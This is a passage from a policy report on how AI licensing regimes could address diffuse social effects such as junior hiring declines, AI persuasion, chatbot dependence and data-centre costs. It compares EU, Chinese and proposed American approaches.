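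The president can veto any of these, and the Associated Press reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Until Congress passes something he will sign, the only binding American criteria for frontier developers are those set by the states. California's apply now, New York's begin in January, and the Illinois audits are more than a year away. The OpenAI, Anthropic and ARI texts are still proposals, and compliance with the White House accord is voluntary.

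## What a social effect is and when it can be measured

California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count harm by the incident, but much of what people fear from AI does not happen in incidents that can be dated. For example, fewer graduates may find a first job, or people may spend their evenings talking to a chatbot instead of to friends. What a licensing authority could do about these changes depends on what exactly they are and how well they can be measured.

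A social effect arises from an activity at scale, so preventing any single instance would make no visible difference. The change appears in a group, usually as a rate or an average, such as the share of new hires who are beginners. The group may be as small as a town that gets a very large data centre. The change may also be welcome, as it would be if cheap AI tutoring raised exam results across a country.

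### Neighbouring kinds of harm

| Kind of harm | What distinguishes it | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual injury | An investigator can trace one person's damage to a product or an act | A chatbot gives a diabetic the wrong insulin dose | A claim for damages |
| Catastrophic accident | One event harms many people | An AI-run cyberattack shuts down a region's hospitals | Safety rules and emergency powers |
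| Breach of rights | Somebody violates a legal entitlement, even if the victim loses no money | A company trains a model on medical records without permission | Courts and regulators |
| Economic externality | A transaction imposes a cost on people who took no part in it | A data centre's generators keep the neighbours awake | Charges, permits or limits |
| Social effect | A group's way of life changes because an activity is widespread | Beginners make up a falling share of new hires | Unsettled |

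Externalities are the easiest of these to confuse with social effects, and the two overlap. If data centres push up a town's electricity bills, residents pay for a deal between other people, and their living conditions change too. But a user who grows lonelier after months with a chatbot chose to use it, so she is a party to the transaction. Economists also usually exclude losses from ordinary competition, because customers gain what the losers lose, so a young analyst who cannot find work because software is cheaper has not suffered an externality. If most of her generation cannot enter the profession, though, the way people live and work has changed.

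### A death and a rise in loneliness

Suppose a man spends weeks talking to a chatbot about suicide and then kills himself. His death is an individual injury, even if it is widely publicized. His family can sue, lawyers can read the conversations, and a court can decide whether the chatbot's design contributed to his death.

Suppose average loneliness rises by a twentieth of a point on a four-point scale among a chatbot's 200 million users. No single user could show that the chatbot, rather than a divorce or a move to a new city, made her lonelier, and her loss would be too small to take to court. The chatbot could still have caused the average to rise. Similarly, a doctor often cannot tell whether heat killed a particular elderly patient, but a statistician can compare deaths during a heatwave with those in a normal summer and see that the heat killed many people.

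The distinction concerns evidence and remedies, not severity, since the man's death is far worse than anything that happened to the average user. A court needs the record of one person's conversations, while a researcher looking for a rise in loneliness needs groups to compare. Some harms belong to both categories. If the suicide rate among users rose, a few deaths might be traceable to a company's product, and the rest would show only in the total.

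### A biased decision and a change in who gets hired

If an employer's screening software marks down an applicant because she is a woman, the employer has breached her rights under existing employment law, and she can bring a claim.

A shift in who gets hired may involve no unlawful decision. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) compared occupations across four countries and estimated that by 2025, about one in 20 new hires of financial analysts had switched from a junior to a senior worker, relative to construction carpenters. Each employer may simply have preferred experience. US federal age discrimination law protects only workers aged 40 and over, so a 23-year-old who lost out to an older candidate has no claim under it.

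A biased tool used by thousands of employers would belong in both categories, since each rejection would breach somebody's rights and the rejections together would change who enters a profession. Discrimination law partly addresses the combined effect, because claimants can sometimes rely on statistics about a group, but it protects only certain groups, and recent graduates are not one of them.

### Foresight, attribution and control

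Three questions determine how much a licensing authority could do about a social effect.

Before release, an authority has only tests, forecasts and experience with earlier models. Tests show what a model can do, but social effects also depend on who uses it and for what. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a taxonomy that separates properties of the model itself, such as its tendency to produce hate speech, from effects on trust, inequality or labour. A developer can examine the former on its own, but the latter depend on deployment.

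**Can the authority attribute the effect to this applicant?** The authority would have to show that AI caused the change and that this company's AI did. The second is hard to show when rivals sell similar models. If four companies each have a quarter of the market and customers can switch easily, refusing one of them a license may leave the effect almost as large as before.

**Can the applicant change the effect?** A developer controls its model's behaviour, prices and terms of use, but not whom its customers hire. If a licence condition requires a result the company cannot bring about, the regulator must either ignore the breach or close the company down for something it could not prevent.

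An effect may pass one of these tests and fail another. Jobs, persuasion, emotional dependence and data centres each pass and fail in a different way.

### Jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used these records to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million workers at a time. They ranked occupations by "exposure", an estimate of how far language models could do the tasks in each job, and divided the ranking into fifths.

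They found no mass job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Had exposed jobs grown as fast as the rest, there would now be 110 young workers in them for every 100 in 2022. There are 89, which is 19% fewer. The same calculation gave a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

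Employers mostly hired fewer beginners. They did not dismiss more of them, and young people left exposed jobs at a lower rate than before. The economists also used Anthropic's data on how people use its model Claude, which separate requests to do a task from requests for help with it. Young workers' employment fell most where people used AI to do the task, and was flat or rising where they mostly used it for help.

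None of this proves that AI caused the gap. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they cannot yet give a definitive answer. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the divergence is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

Education also makes the effect of AI harder to isolate. In the sample of firms that the economists could follow back to 2018, young workers' employment growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the difference to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8, which the economists could not reliably distinguish from chance. Either a slump in demand for graduates unrelated to AI or AI that replaces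 the kind of knowledge universities teach would produce this pattern.

Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can be done from home, and managers find it harder to train and supervise beginners at a distance. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and by suitability for home working, and found a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. Taken alone, high exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they put both into one model, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and often became undetectable.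 They also found a similar fall at firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022.

The decline in junior hiring may have causes other than AI. The Harvard economist David Deming, quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), says that it began about six months before ChatGPT came out. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026) describes a study in which the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, although those without degrees do much less work that AI could affect. Lambert and Schindler also cite a Danish study that linked surveys of AI use to official employment records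 and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a partial reply. They repeated their comparison using Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, and the difference fell only from about 18 points to 15. The gap has also kept widening in 2026, long after the move to home working. However, the two teams measure different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young people in jobs at American firms, while Lambert and Schindler calculate the junior share of new hires in four countries, with data that stop earlier. Remote work and AI may also not be separate causes. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post in the economics newsletter Forked Lightning, argues that the pandemic broke junior jobs into routine digital tasks that machines could then take over. If so, the decline can't be divided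 neatly between remote work and AI.

The gap among young workers looks real, at least in firms like those in the ADP sample, but its cause is still disputed. A regulator would have trouble using it to decide whether to license or certify a developer. Exposure scores identify the occupations where young people's employment later fell. But an official who relied on the scores alone would also have forecast losses for workers aged 35 to 49, whose employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%.

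Attribution to one developer is weaker still, because payroll records do not show whether an employer uses a model, or whose. Developers also have limited control, because although they can design a product to assist workers instead of replacing them, their customers decide how many people to employ. Developers do have information about how their models are used. Anthropic's data on requests to Claude helped the economists separate automation from assistance, and other developers presumably hold similar records.

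### Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to test in advance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported the work. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. A comparison group talked to a chatbot about something non-political.

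AI beat every kind of human opponent. Its effect was 8.2 points larger than that of ordinary members of the public and 4.6 points larger than that of elite debaters. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters using the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

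The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Without these limits, it replied almost at once with messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds and averaged 54 words. This let it make about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. The total number of claims predicted how far people changed their minds better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when their partner gave them false information.

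The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser whose firm had worked for the charity. The AI raised average donations by about 21 pence over the comparison group, and the fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on the people who answered a follow-up survey had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new choice about four and a half months later. An average shift of 1.9 points could still matter in a close vote, but the participants were paid to have a conversation that most voters would ignore or abandon.

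A developer could run this kind of experiment before release, and ARI's proposed test for harmful manipulation would presumably be similar. Estimating the effect on an election would also require knowing how many voters will have such conversations, how often, and on whose behalf. If both sides used equally good persuaders, some of the effects might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a message's reach tends to matter more than its persuasiveness.

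Test results also depend on what the examiners tell the model to do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting findings on whether messages tailored to a person's psychology work better than general ones. Matz and colleagues found a significant advantage in 2024, while an earlier study by Hackenburg's group found only a small one. Examiners who chose a less effective technique could therefore pass a model that would be much more persuasive when used by a skilled campaign.

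Hackenburg and colleagues used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. A political campaign that lost access to one could switch to another, and nobody could easily work out afterwards which model had moved a particular group of voters. The researchers point out that the supplier of a widely used model can decide which positions it will argue for. This kind of influence would be easier to trace, because outsiders could test whether a company's assistant consistently favoured one side by asking it to argue both.

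Developers have more control here than over jobs. Some models in the experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less so, which suggests that a company's training choices affect accuracy. A company could also shorten its model's messages in political conversations, although this would make the product less useful to people who want thorough answers. Neither measure binds people who run their own copy of a model with public weights.

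### Emotional dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran to study how regular chatbot use affects people. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive use.

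People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, spent less time with others, and scored higher on dependence and compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to use it beyond the minimum. A bad month may have led some of them to talk to the chatbot more, so this link does not show that heavy use caused loneliness.

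Across all the groups, loneliness fell slightly, and so did time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

Random assignment makes comparisons between designs more reliable. At the same length of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, although the advantage faded among heavier users. But the voices also changed how long people stayed. Users of the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and text users 4.4, so comparing people at equal lengths of use leaves out part of the voice's effect.

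People who discussed personal matters with the chatbot were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on it. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. Without trial evidence, a regulator who expected intimate conversation to be the danger might have restricted the wrong use by limiting companionship and leaving general assistance alone.

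Averages also hide the people most at risk. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed over 3 million conversations by automated means and surveyed more than 4,000 users for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. If one user in a thousand became dependent on a service with 500 million users, that would be 500,000 people, but a trial with 981 participants would probably include at most one of them.

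A four-week trial could fit into a release schedule, but it would miss slower changes. A year-long trial might end after the company had replaced the model. The 2025 trial, for example, tested GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Much of the useful evidence will therefore come after release.

Attribution is easier than for jobs or persuasion, because the company has a record of each user's conversations and can compare versions of its own product. It is still imperfect, since about a third of the participants had regularly used other assistants, such as Gemini or Claude. Control is the strongest point. The researchers created the neutral and expressive voices by changing the model's standing instructions, so a developer can alter features it suspects of encouraging dependence without training a new model.

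### Data centres

Data centres affect a particular place, which makes their effects easier to predict. An operator has to ask for a grid connection and usually for planning permission, so engineers can estimate the site's demand for electricity and water before anyone builds it. The effect on household bills is harder to predict because it also depends on the utility's pricing rules. If a utility spends $300 million on lines and substations for a new site, each customer pays $300 if it spreads the cost over a million customers, and nothing if it charges the operator.

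Public opposition is easier to document than cost. Besides the local ballot measures, Crowell & Moring report a November exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. William Lawrence, a Democrat from Michigan, won a House seat after campaigning mainly against local data centres. These results show that many voters care about the subject, but not how much anyone's bill went up. Because the poll question combined AI with data centres, it also cannot separate worry about a nearby building from worry about the technology.

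Several bills in Congress address the effects of data centres directly. Senator Warner's bill would make data centres disclose their emissions and their energy and water use, and would tie tax benefits to efficiency standards. Representative Greg Landsman's would make them pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need. A bipartisan bill, which the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance, would direct the federal energy regulator to protect other customers from costs that data centres create. All three would regulate the site or its electricity supply, regardless of what the AI models inside can do.

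That approach suits the effect because an official can attribute a site's demand to its operator by reading the meter, and the operator can choose another location, install different cooling or pay for the grid upgrade. A rise in regional prices is harder to attribute because it may come from many sites at once. The operator may also be a cloud company that rents computing power to several AI developers. A condition on one developer's licence would then affect the building only through the rental contract, while a condition on the site would apply regardless of who rented it.

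### How often developers measure social effects

Developers rarely publish much about their models' social effects. Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outside researchers. They scored each from 0 to 3 for detail in seven areas: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, and 3 meant enough detail for a reader to understand and interpret the results. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

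Part of that difference probably comes from how the researchers chose their sources. They found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each topic, so those studies had something to report, while a developer scored 0 for every topic it left out. The low average for developers still means that most said little or nothing in most areas. Only about 8% of their reports covered the working conditions of data labellers and moderators. Reporting on environmental impact fell markedly after the third quarter of 2023. This matters for data centres because outsiders cannot calculate their impact without the developer's figures. One person at a developer told the researchers that some computing suppliers would not even give the postcode of their data centres.

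The seven areas also leave out most of the effects discussed here. Reuel and colleagues studied only properties that developers can assess without knowing how customers will use a model, so they excluded wider effects on jobs, trust and the concentration of power. A developer could have scored 3 in every area without measuring whether its product changed hiring, public opinion or loneliness. The scores measured how fully developers reported their evaluations, not the quality of those evaluations.

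Ten interviews with people at commercial and non-profit developers suggest why the gaps persist. Several described practical obstacles, such as a lack of staff and of accepted methods, particularly for privacy and labour conditions. These obstacles cannot explain the fall in environmental reporting, because developers had published those figures before. One interviewee said the environment had become a "touchy subject" and companies did not want to look bad. Another said developers often run evaluations only if the results help sell the product or affect business figures, "or if regulation forces us".

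## AI rules and proposals that include a social condition

Rules in the European Union and China refer to society at large, unlike the American state laws on frontier AI. Two proposals, one from a member of Congress and one from two law professors, would go further. The wording of each rule or proposal matters less than who applies it and whether that authority could reject a company because of it.

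### "Society as a whole" in the EU's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Article 1, reproduced in the ETO AGORA database of AI laws, lists democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection among the act's concerns, alongside health, safety and fundamental rights. Most of the act regulates particular uses of AI. It bans some, such as inferring a person's political opinions from biometric data, and sets conditions for a limited number of others, which the European Commission describes as high-risk because they could harm people's safety or fundamental rights. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers train, and its heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk".

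The act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' wide reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale to the businesses and customers who build on the model. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, adds negative effects on democratic processes and on "public and economic security". No American text in force is as broad. Read on its own, "the society as a whole" could cover a fall in junior hiring, a rise in loneliness or a distorted election.

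Suppose a developer releases a model so good at office work that employers across Europe stop hiring trainee accountants. The loss of these jobs plausibly harms society as a whole, so it seems to fit the definition, but it becomes harder to fit at each stage of applying the act.

The model must first fall under the act. Sayssa (2025) explains in *Systemic risk* that the act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission, but may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument, and EY (2025) notes that it can also designate a model without being notified. It can consider the number of users when designating a model, but not the effects on accountants.

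The harm must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities. If employers could have replaced the trainees with an older and cheaper model, the developer can argue that the risk does not come from those capabilities. The same argument would apply to much of the loneliness that chatbots might cause, because companion apps won devoted users years ago with much weaker models. This part of the definition therefore tends to leave out the many social effects that come from wide use of ordinary AI.

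The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain good security, but it does not spell out how. The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted at the European Commission's invitation. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates its publication to 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a straightforward way to show that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

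The Code's safety chapter repeats the act's broad types of risk, including risks to society as a whole, and each company is expected to consider which of them its model might pose. Every signatory must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Although "risks to society as a whole" could cover the whole labour market, the trainee accountants would come into the assessment only if the developer chose to add them. The developer also writes its own criteria for how much of each risk is acceptable, although the Commission's AI Office can review its reasoning.

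Harmful manipulation is the only one of the four that is mainly a social effect. The Code describes it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. This is wider than the American proposal from ARI, which emphasises foreign influence operations. But "strategic" suggests a plan, so the description fits badly if an assistant with 200 million users gradually makes their opinions more alike without anyone intending it.

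The drafters had a reasonable case for a short list. A company cannot show that its model is safe for "society as a whole", whereas researchers have at least a workable method for testing persuasion before release. But ease of measurement does not fully explain the choice, because the Code also includes loss of control, which has no accepted measure. The four subjects resemble those that developers' own safety teams were already studying.

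Developers must notify the Commission about a model but don't need its approval before selling it. Afterwards, the Commission can demand information, run its own evaluation, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. To require a developer to reduce a risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The Commission could therefore legally withdraw a model from the European market because of a social effect, but officials would have to prove a cause that labour economists still dispute, even with payroll records for millions of workers.

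### China's test of public influence

Chinese officials apply a social criterion to generative AI services before launch, and they can refuse a service. Since August 2023, Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services has required anyone offering the public a service with "public opinion properties or social mobilisation capacity" to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the state. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had already used the phrase in 2018 for forums, microblogs, chat groups and live-streaming, where a message could reach many people or bring them together.

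The phrase has no numerical threshold, and in practice officials have applied it to most chatbots open to the public. A company tests its own model and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, which examines them before the national office decides. The regulator counted 302 services that had completed this process by the end of 2024. The process is officially a filing, but it amounts to licensing because a covered service cannot lawfully open to the public until officials accept the filing. The rule does not cover research models or tools that a company uses only internally.

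A technical standard from early 2024 sets out what a company has to prove. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert the state or damaging the national image. The other four cover discrimination, including by ethnicity, sex, age and occupation; unfair commercial conduct; violations of personal rights; and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

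Assessors sample questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that the company has marked as forbidden. It may refuse no more than 5% of a third set, which contains questions it should answer on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. A developer therefore cannot pass by training its model to avoid politics.

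The social criterion determines who must apply, but assessors then judge applicants by the rules on content. They do not ask whether people who use the service become better informed, more divided or more isolated. Under the 2023 rules, a chatbot could pass even if it slowly detached its users from their friends, but it would fail if it gave an accurate account of the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989.

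A government that judges effects on public opinion is also judging opinion about itself. It can treat criticism as a social harm and suppress it through the same forms, tests and officials it uses against ethnic slurs. The rules against discrimination may still protect people. But the regulator publishes lists of the services it accepts without giving reasons for rejecting others, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company failed because of hate speech or because of its answers about history. Companies probably respond by censoring more than the rules require, since a delayed launch hurts them more than a bland answer.

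China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, come much closer to covering a social effect as researchers would study it. The regulator's December 2025 draft covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. Under the draft, providers could not aim to replace users' social lives or make users dependent. They would have to watch for signs of dependence and intervene, and have a person take over a conversation if a user threatened suicide. The service would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A provider would need a security assessment once it reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and app stores would have to check that it had one.

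These duties concern things a developer can change, which is an advantage over a rule about employment. The triggers also depend on how many people use a service instead of how much computing power went into its model, which suits an effect that arises from scale. The evidence for the particular measures is weaker. The typical participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial used the chatbot for only a few minutes a day, so a two-hour reminder would have done nothing for them, though it might help the small number of very heavy users.

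Dependence is also hard to detect without reading people's most private conversations. A government might reasonably accept that loss of privacy to protect lonely users, but a state that polices political opinion could use the same monitoring to do so. The draft's list of forbidden content began with threats to national security and harm to the nation's honour, ahead of the clauses on emotional manipulation. A country that wanted to protect users without controlling political opinion would at least need to put the two tasks under separate authorities, publish reasons for refusals and let companies challenge them in an independent court.

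### The National AI Charter framework

The widest social conditions in any American proposal come from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle. At a hearing she hosted in September 2026, she announced that she would seek a "national federal charter" for AI companies, similar to the one for banks, according to News India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI*. She released a framework for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October. The framework is still an outline, although Jayapal and the progressive news site Common Dreams have both called it a bill.

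Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) gives the most detailed account. A company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its right to operate, and a new National AI Charter Authority would decide for smaller companies. Every charter would need approval again after ten years. Companies would have a legal duty to identify and prevent "systemic risks and public harm", and their executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The Authority would supervise them, with advice from a bipartisan council of state attorneys general.

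The framework would require the company's board to include a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board. The company would have to recognise a union and bargain with it. It could not compel employees to train AI systems designed to replace them, and the framework would also restrict the use of AI to cut pay. High-risk systems would need federal tests and approval before release, and inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. A "Monopoly Data Tax" would help fund payments to Americans.

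The framework would also break up existing businesses. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Jayapal said on 1 December that Amazon Web Services would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). A chartered company also could not take part in search or social media, so neither Google nor Meta could keep its present form.

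In *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office argues that when Congress treats privacy, children's safety, workers' rights and market concentration as separate issues, lobbyists can split the coalition of people affected and stall each bill in turn. A charter would combine these issues in one law and make its requirements conditions of entry. The argument is as much about tactics as regulation, but a single bill with this many opponents is also easier to stall.

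Most of the harms Jayapal lists are less diffuse than "public harm" suggests. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she opens with an individual injury, the death of a 19-year-old named Sam. She then lists deepfakes, theft from artists, prices set by surveillance, and AI that denies people housing or medical care. Somebody could complain about each of these, and a regulator could forbid the conduct without measuring any change in society. Chatbots that build emotional dependence in children and pollution from data centres come closer to social effects.

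The charter mostly deals with social effects by changing who makes decisions inside the company. The advantage is that a union can get a seat on the board without anyone having to prove that a model caused a fall in hiring. Similarly, the ban on owning social media could limit a company's influence on public opinion without a test of how persuasive its models are or how far its messages reach. The ban keeps the most persuasive models apart from the largest audiences, and a message's reach tends to matter more than its persuasiveness.

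The disadvantage is that nobody knows what the new directors would achieve. One union director on a board of eleven could raise job losses and still be outvoted. That director would presumably represent the developer's own staff, who are in a very different position from trainee accountants at its customers. If the duties on pay and training bind only chartered companies, they protect software engineers in San Francisco but not most of the people whose jobs the software might replace.

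Congress could certainly deny a company a charter on social grounds, because it does not have to limit itself to particular grounds. It could refuse a developer over working conditions, or because a committee chairman disliked its chief executive. Legislators do not normally give reasons that a court could review, so the companies with the most at stake would have less protection from arbitrary treatment than small ones applying to the Authority. Delay might be a greater danger than hostility. If a charter lapsed whenever Congress failed to vote on its renewal, an unrelated dispute could shut down a service that millions of people use, and members would be under great pressure to approve everything. Congress could avoid this by letting a charter continue until it voted against it, but renewal would then mean much less.

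Broadband Breakfast identifies the framework's largest gap, the lack of a definition of "AI company". The term might cover only firms that train frontier models, or it might include a hospital that adapts an open model to read its scans. The $1 billion valuation threshold does not settle this, because a start-up can reach that value without training a frontier model. The framework does not say how separation would apply to particular corporate structures. If a firm that only owns data centres would not need a charter, separating infrastructure from models would put the data centres that anger local voters outside the charter. A drafter would also have to define "public benefit" in terms an official could check.

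The praise that Common Dreams quotes comes from allies. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have met public terms for generations. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the plan would bring "desperately needed rules of the road". President Trump and the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, had already opposed legislative restrictions on the industry. In a podcast interview with Jayapal for *Organized Money*, Dayen (2026) placed the charter among ideas ranging from a ban on superintelligence to self-regulation like that of banks, and asked why the country needs new rules if it does not enforce the old ones. Jayapal's office says the charter would address this by confirming that existing laws apply to AI and making any breach of them a breach of the charter, so a company that ignored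 a fine could lose its right to operate.

For now, the framework may be most useful as a list of terms from which other members can borrow.

### A justification before use

Gianclaudio Malgieri of Leiden University and Frank Pasquale of Cornell proposed in *From Transparency to Justification* (2022) that the law should presume high-risk AI to be unlawful until its developer shows otherwise. They developed the idea in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), while the AI Act was still a draft. Under that proposal, a company would get a licence only if it could show that its system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable.

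Malgieri and Pasquale first argue that remedies applied after a product launches fail. Litigation can take years, and a large company may treat a fine as a cost of business. When Italy's data protection authority acted in 2023 against Replika, a companion chatbot, and against ChatGPT, many users were distressed at losing a service they had come to rely on. Malgieri and Pasquale think the Italian decisions were right, but they also say that by then regulators would hurt people whether they banned the product or left it alone. A check before launch avoids this. Early checks are especially useful for emotional dependence, because the dependence itself makes the product hard to withdraw.

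Malgieri and Pasquale distinguish an explanation, which describes how a system reached a result, from a justification, which needs a norm from outside the system and proof that the system meets it. A bank could explain exactly how its software turned down a loan, and the explanation might show that the software was unfair. Malgieri and Pasquale take their norms mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which requires organisations to use personal data fairly, accurately, for a stated purpose and no more than necessary. An employer with a hiring tool would have to show, for instance, that it did not collect data on applicants' religion or plans to have children.

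Under the proposal, the same inference could get a licence for one purpose and not for another. Researchers found tremors too small for a human observer to notice in the mouse movements of people who had searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease. A health provider might get permission to use such tremors for early diagnosis, while a company that wanted to discriminate against people with the disease would not. Malgieri and Pasquale treat facial recognition similarly, allowing a specialised database of terrorists' faces but not a system that catches people for speeding.

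They call the draft AI Act a "timid" version of this approach for three reasons. It required an assessment before sale only for a fixed list of high-risk uses, which left out most chatbots, including those that affect users' emotions. The assessment hardly mentioned fairness or vulnerable people. The documents stayed confidential, so people who suffered harm could not use them to challenge a decision. The final act partly addresses the second problem by making some users of high-risk systems, such as public bodies, assess the effect on fundamental rights. But for most of the listed uses, the company that provides the system still carries out its own conformity assessment.

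One objection that Malgieri and Pasquale discuss is that no regulator could administer such a system when companies of every size use AI. They would start with the largest companies' most troubling practices, for example systems that affect more than a million people. They would not exempt small firms altogether, because a start-up that grades students can do serious damage. Another objection is that European standards bodies lack the expertise to judge questions of rights. Malgieri and Pasquale agree, but would give these bodies more money and power and use them until something better exists.

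In the United States, companies would also claim that restricting what software may infer violates free speech. Malgieri and Pasquale reply that Americans already accept such limits in finance. Federal law bars lenders from scoring applicants by race, sex or religion, and California, Hawaii and Massachusetts do not let car insurers use credit scores. These laws show that a legislature can forbid certain uses of information, but they are weaker evidence for licensing, because they apply to every lender or insurer without requiring prior approval of each scoring system.

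Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal would refuse licences by default, and the grounds for refusal would include unfairness and manipulation. But most of its tests concern how a system treats individuals. A hiring tool could treat every job applicant fairly and accurately while employers used it to stop hiring beginners. They recognise that accurate decisions can still perpetuate social injustice, and they want licensing to steer AI in "more socially useful directions", but a licence applicant would not have to prove that society will benefit. Radiation law calls that more demanding test "justification".

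The proposal also fits frontier models poorly. It works best when a system has one purpose that an official can approve or reject, but a general model may both diagnose tremors and write advertisements. Licensing each use would put most of the burden on the hospitals, banks and employers that build products on the model. They know what each product is for, but they are often less able than the developer to test the underlying model.

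A presumption of unlawfulness would have its greatest effect where the evidence is unclear. The evidence on junior hiring, for example, is too unclear for an official to prove that AI has reduced it, or for a developer to prove that its model would not. Until the measurements improved, a licensing test that included such effects would in practice admit every applicant if officials had the burden of proof, and none if developers did, even those whose products created jobs.

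## Do legal, technical and economic tests leave social effects out?

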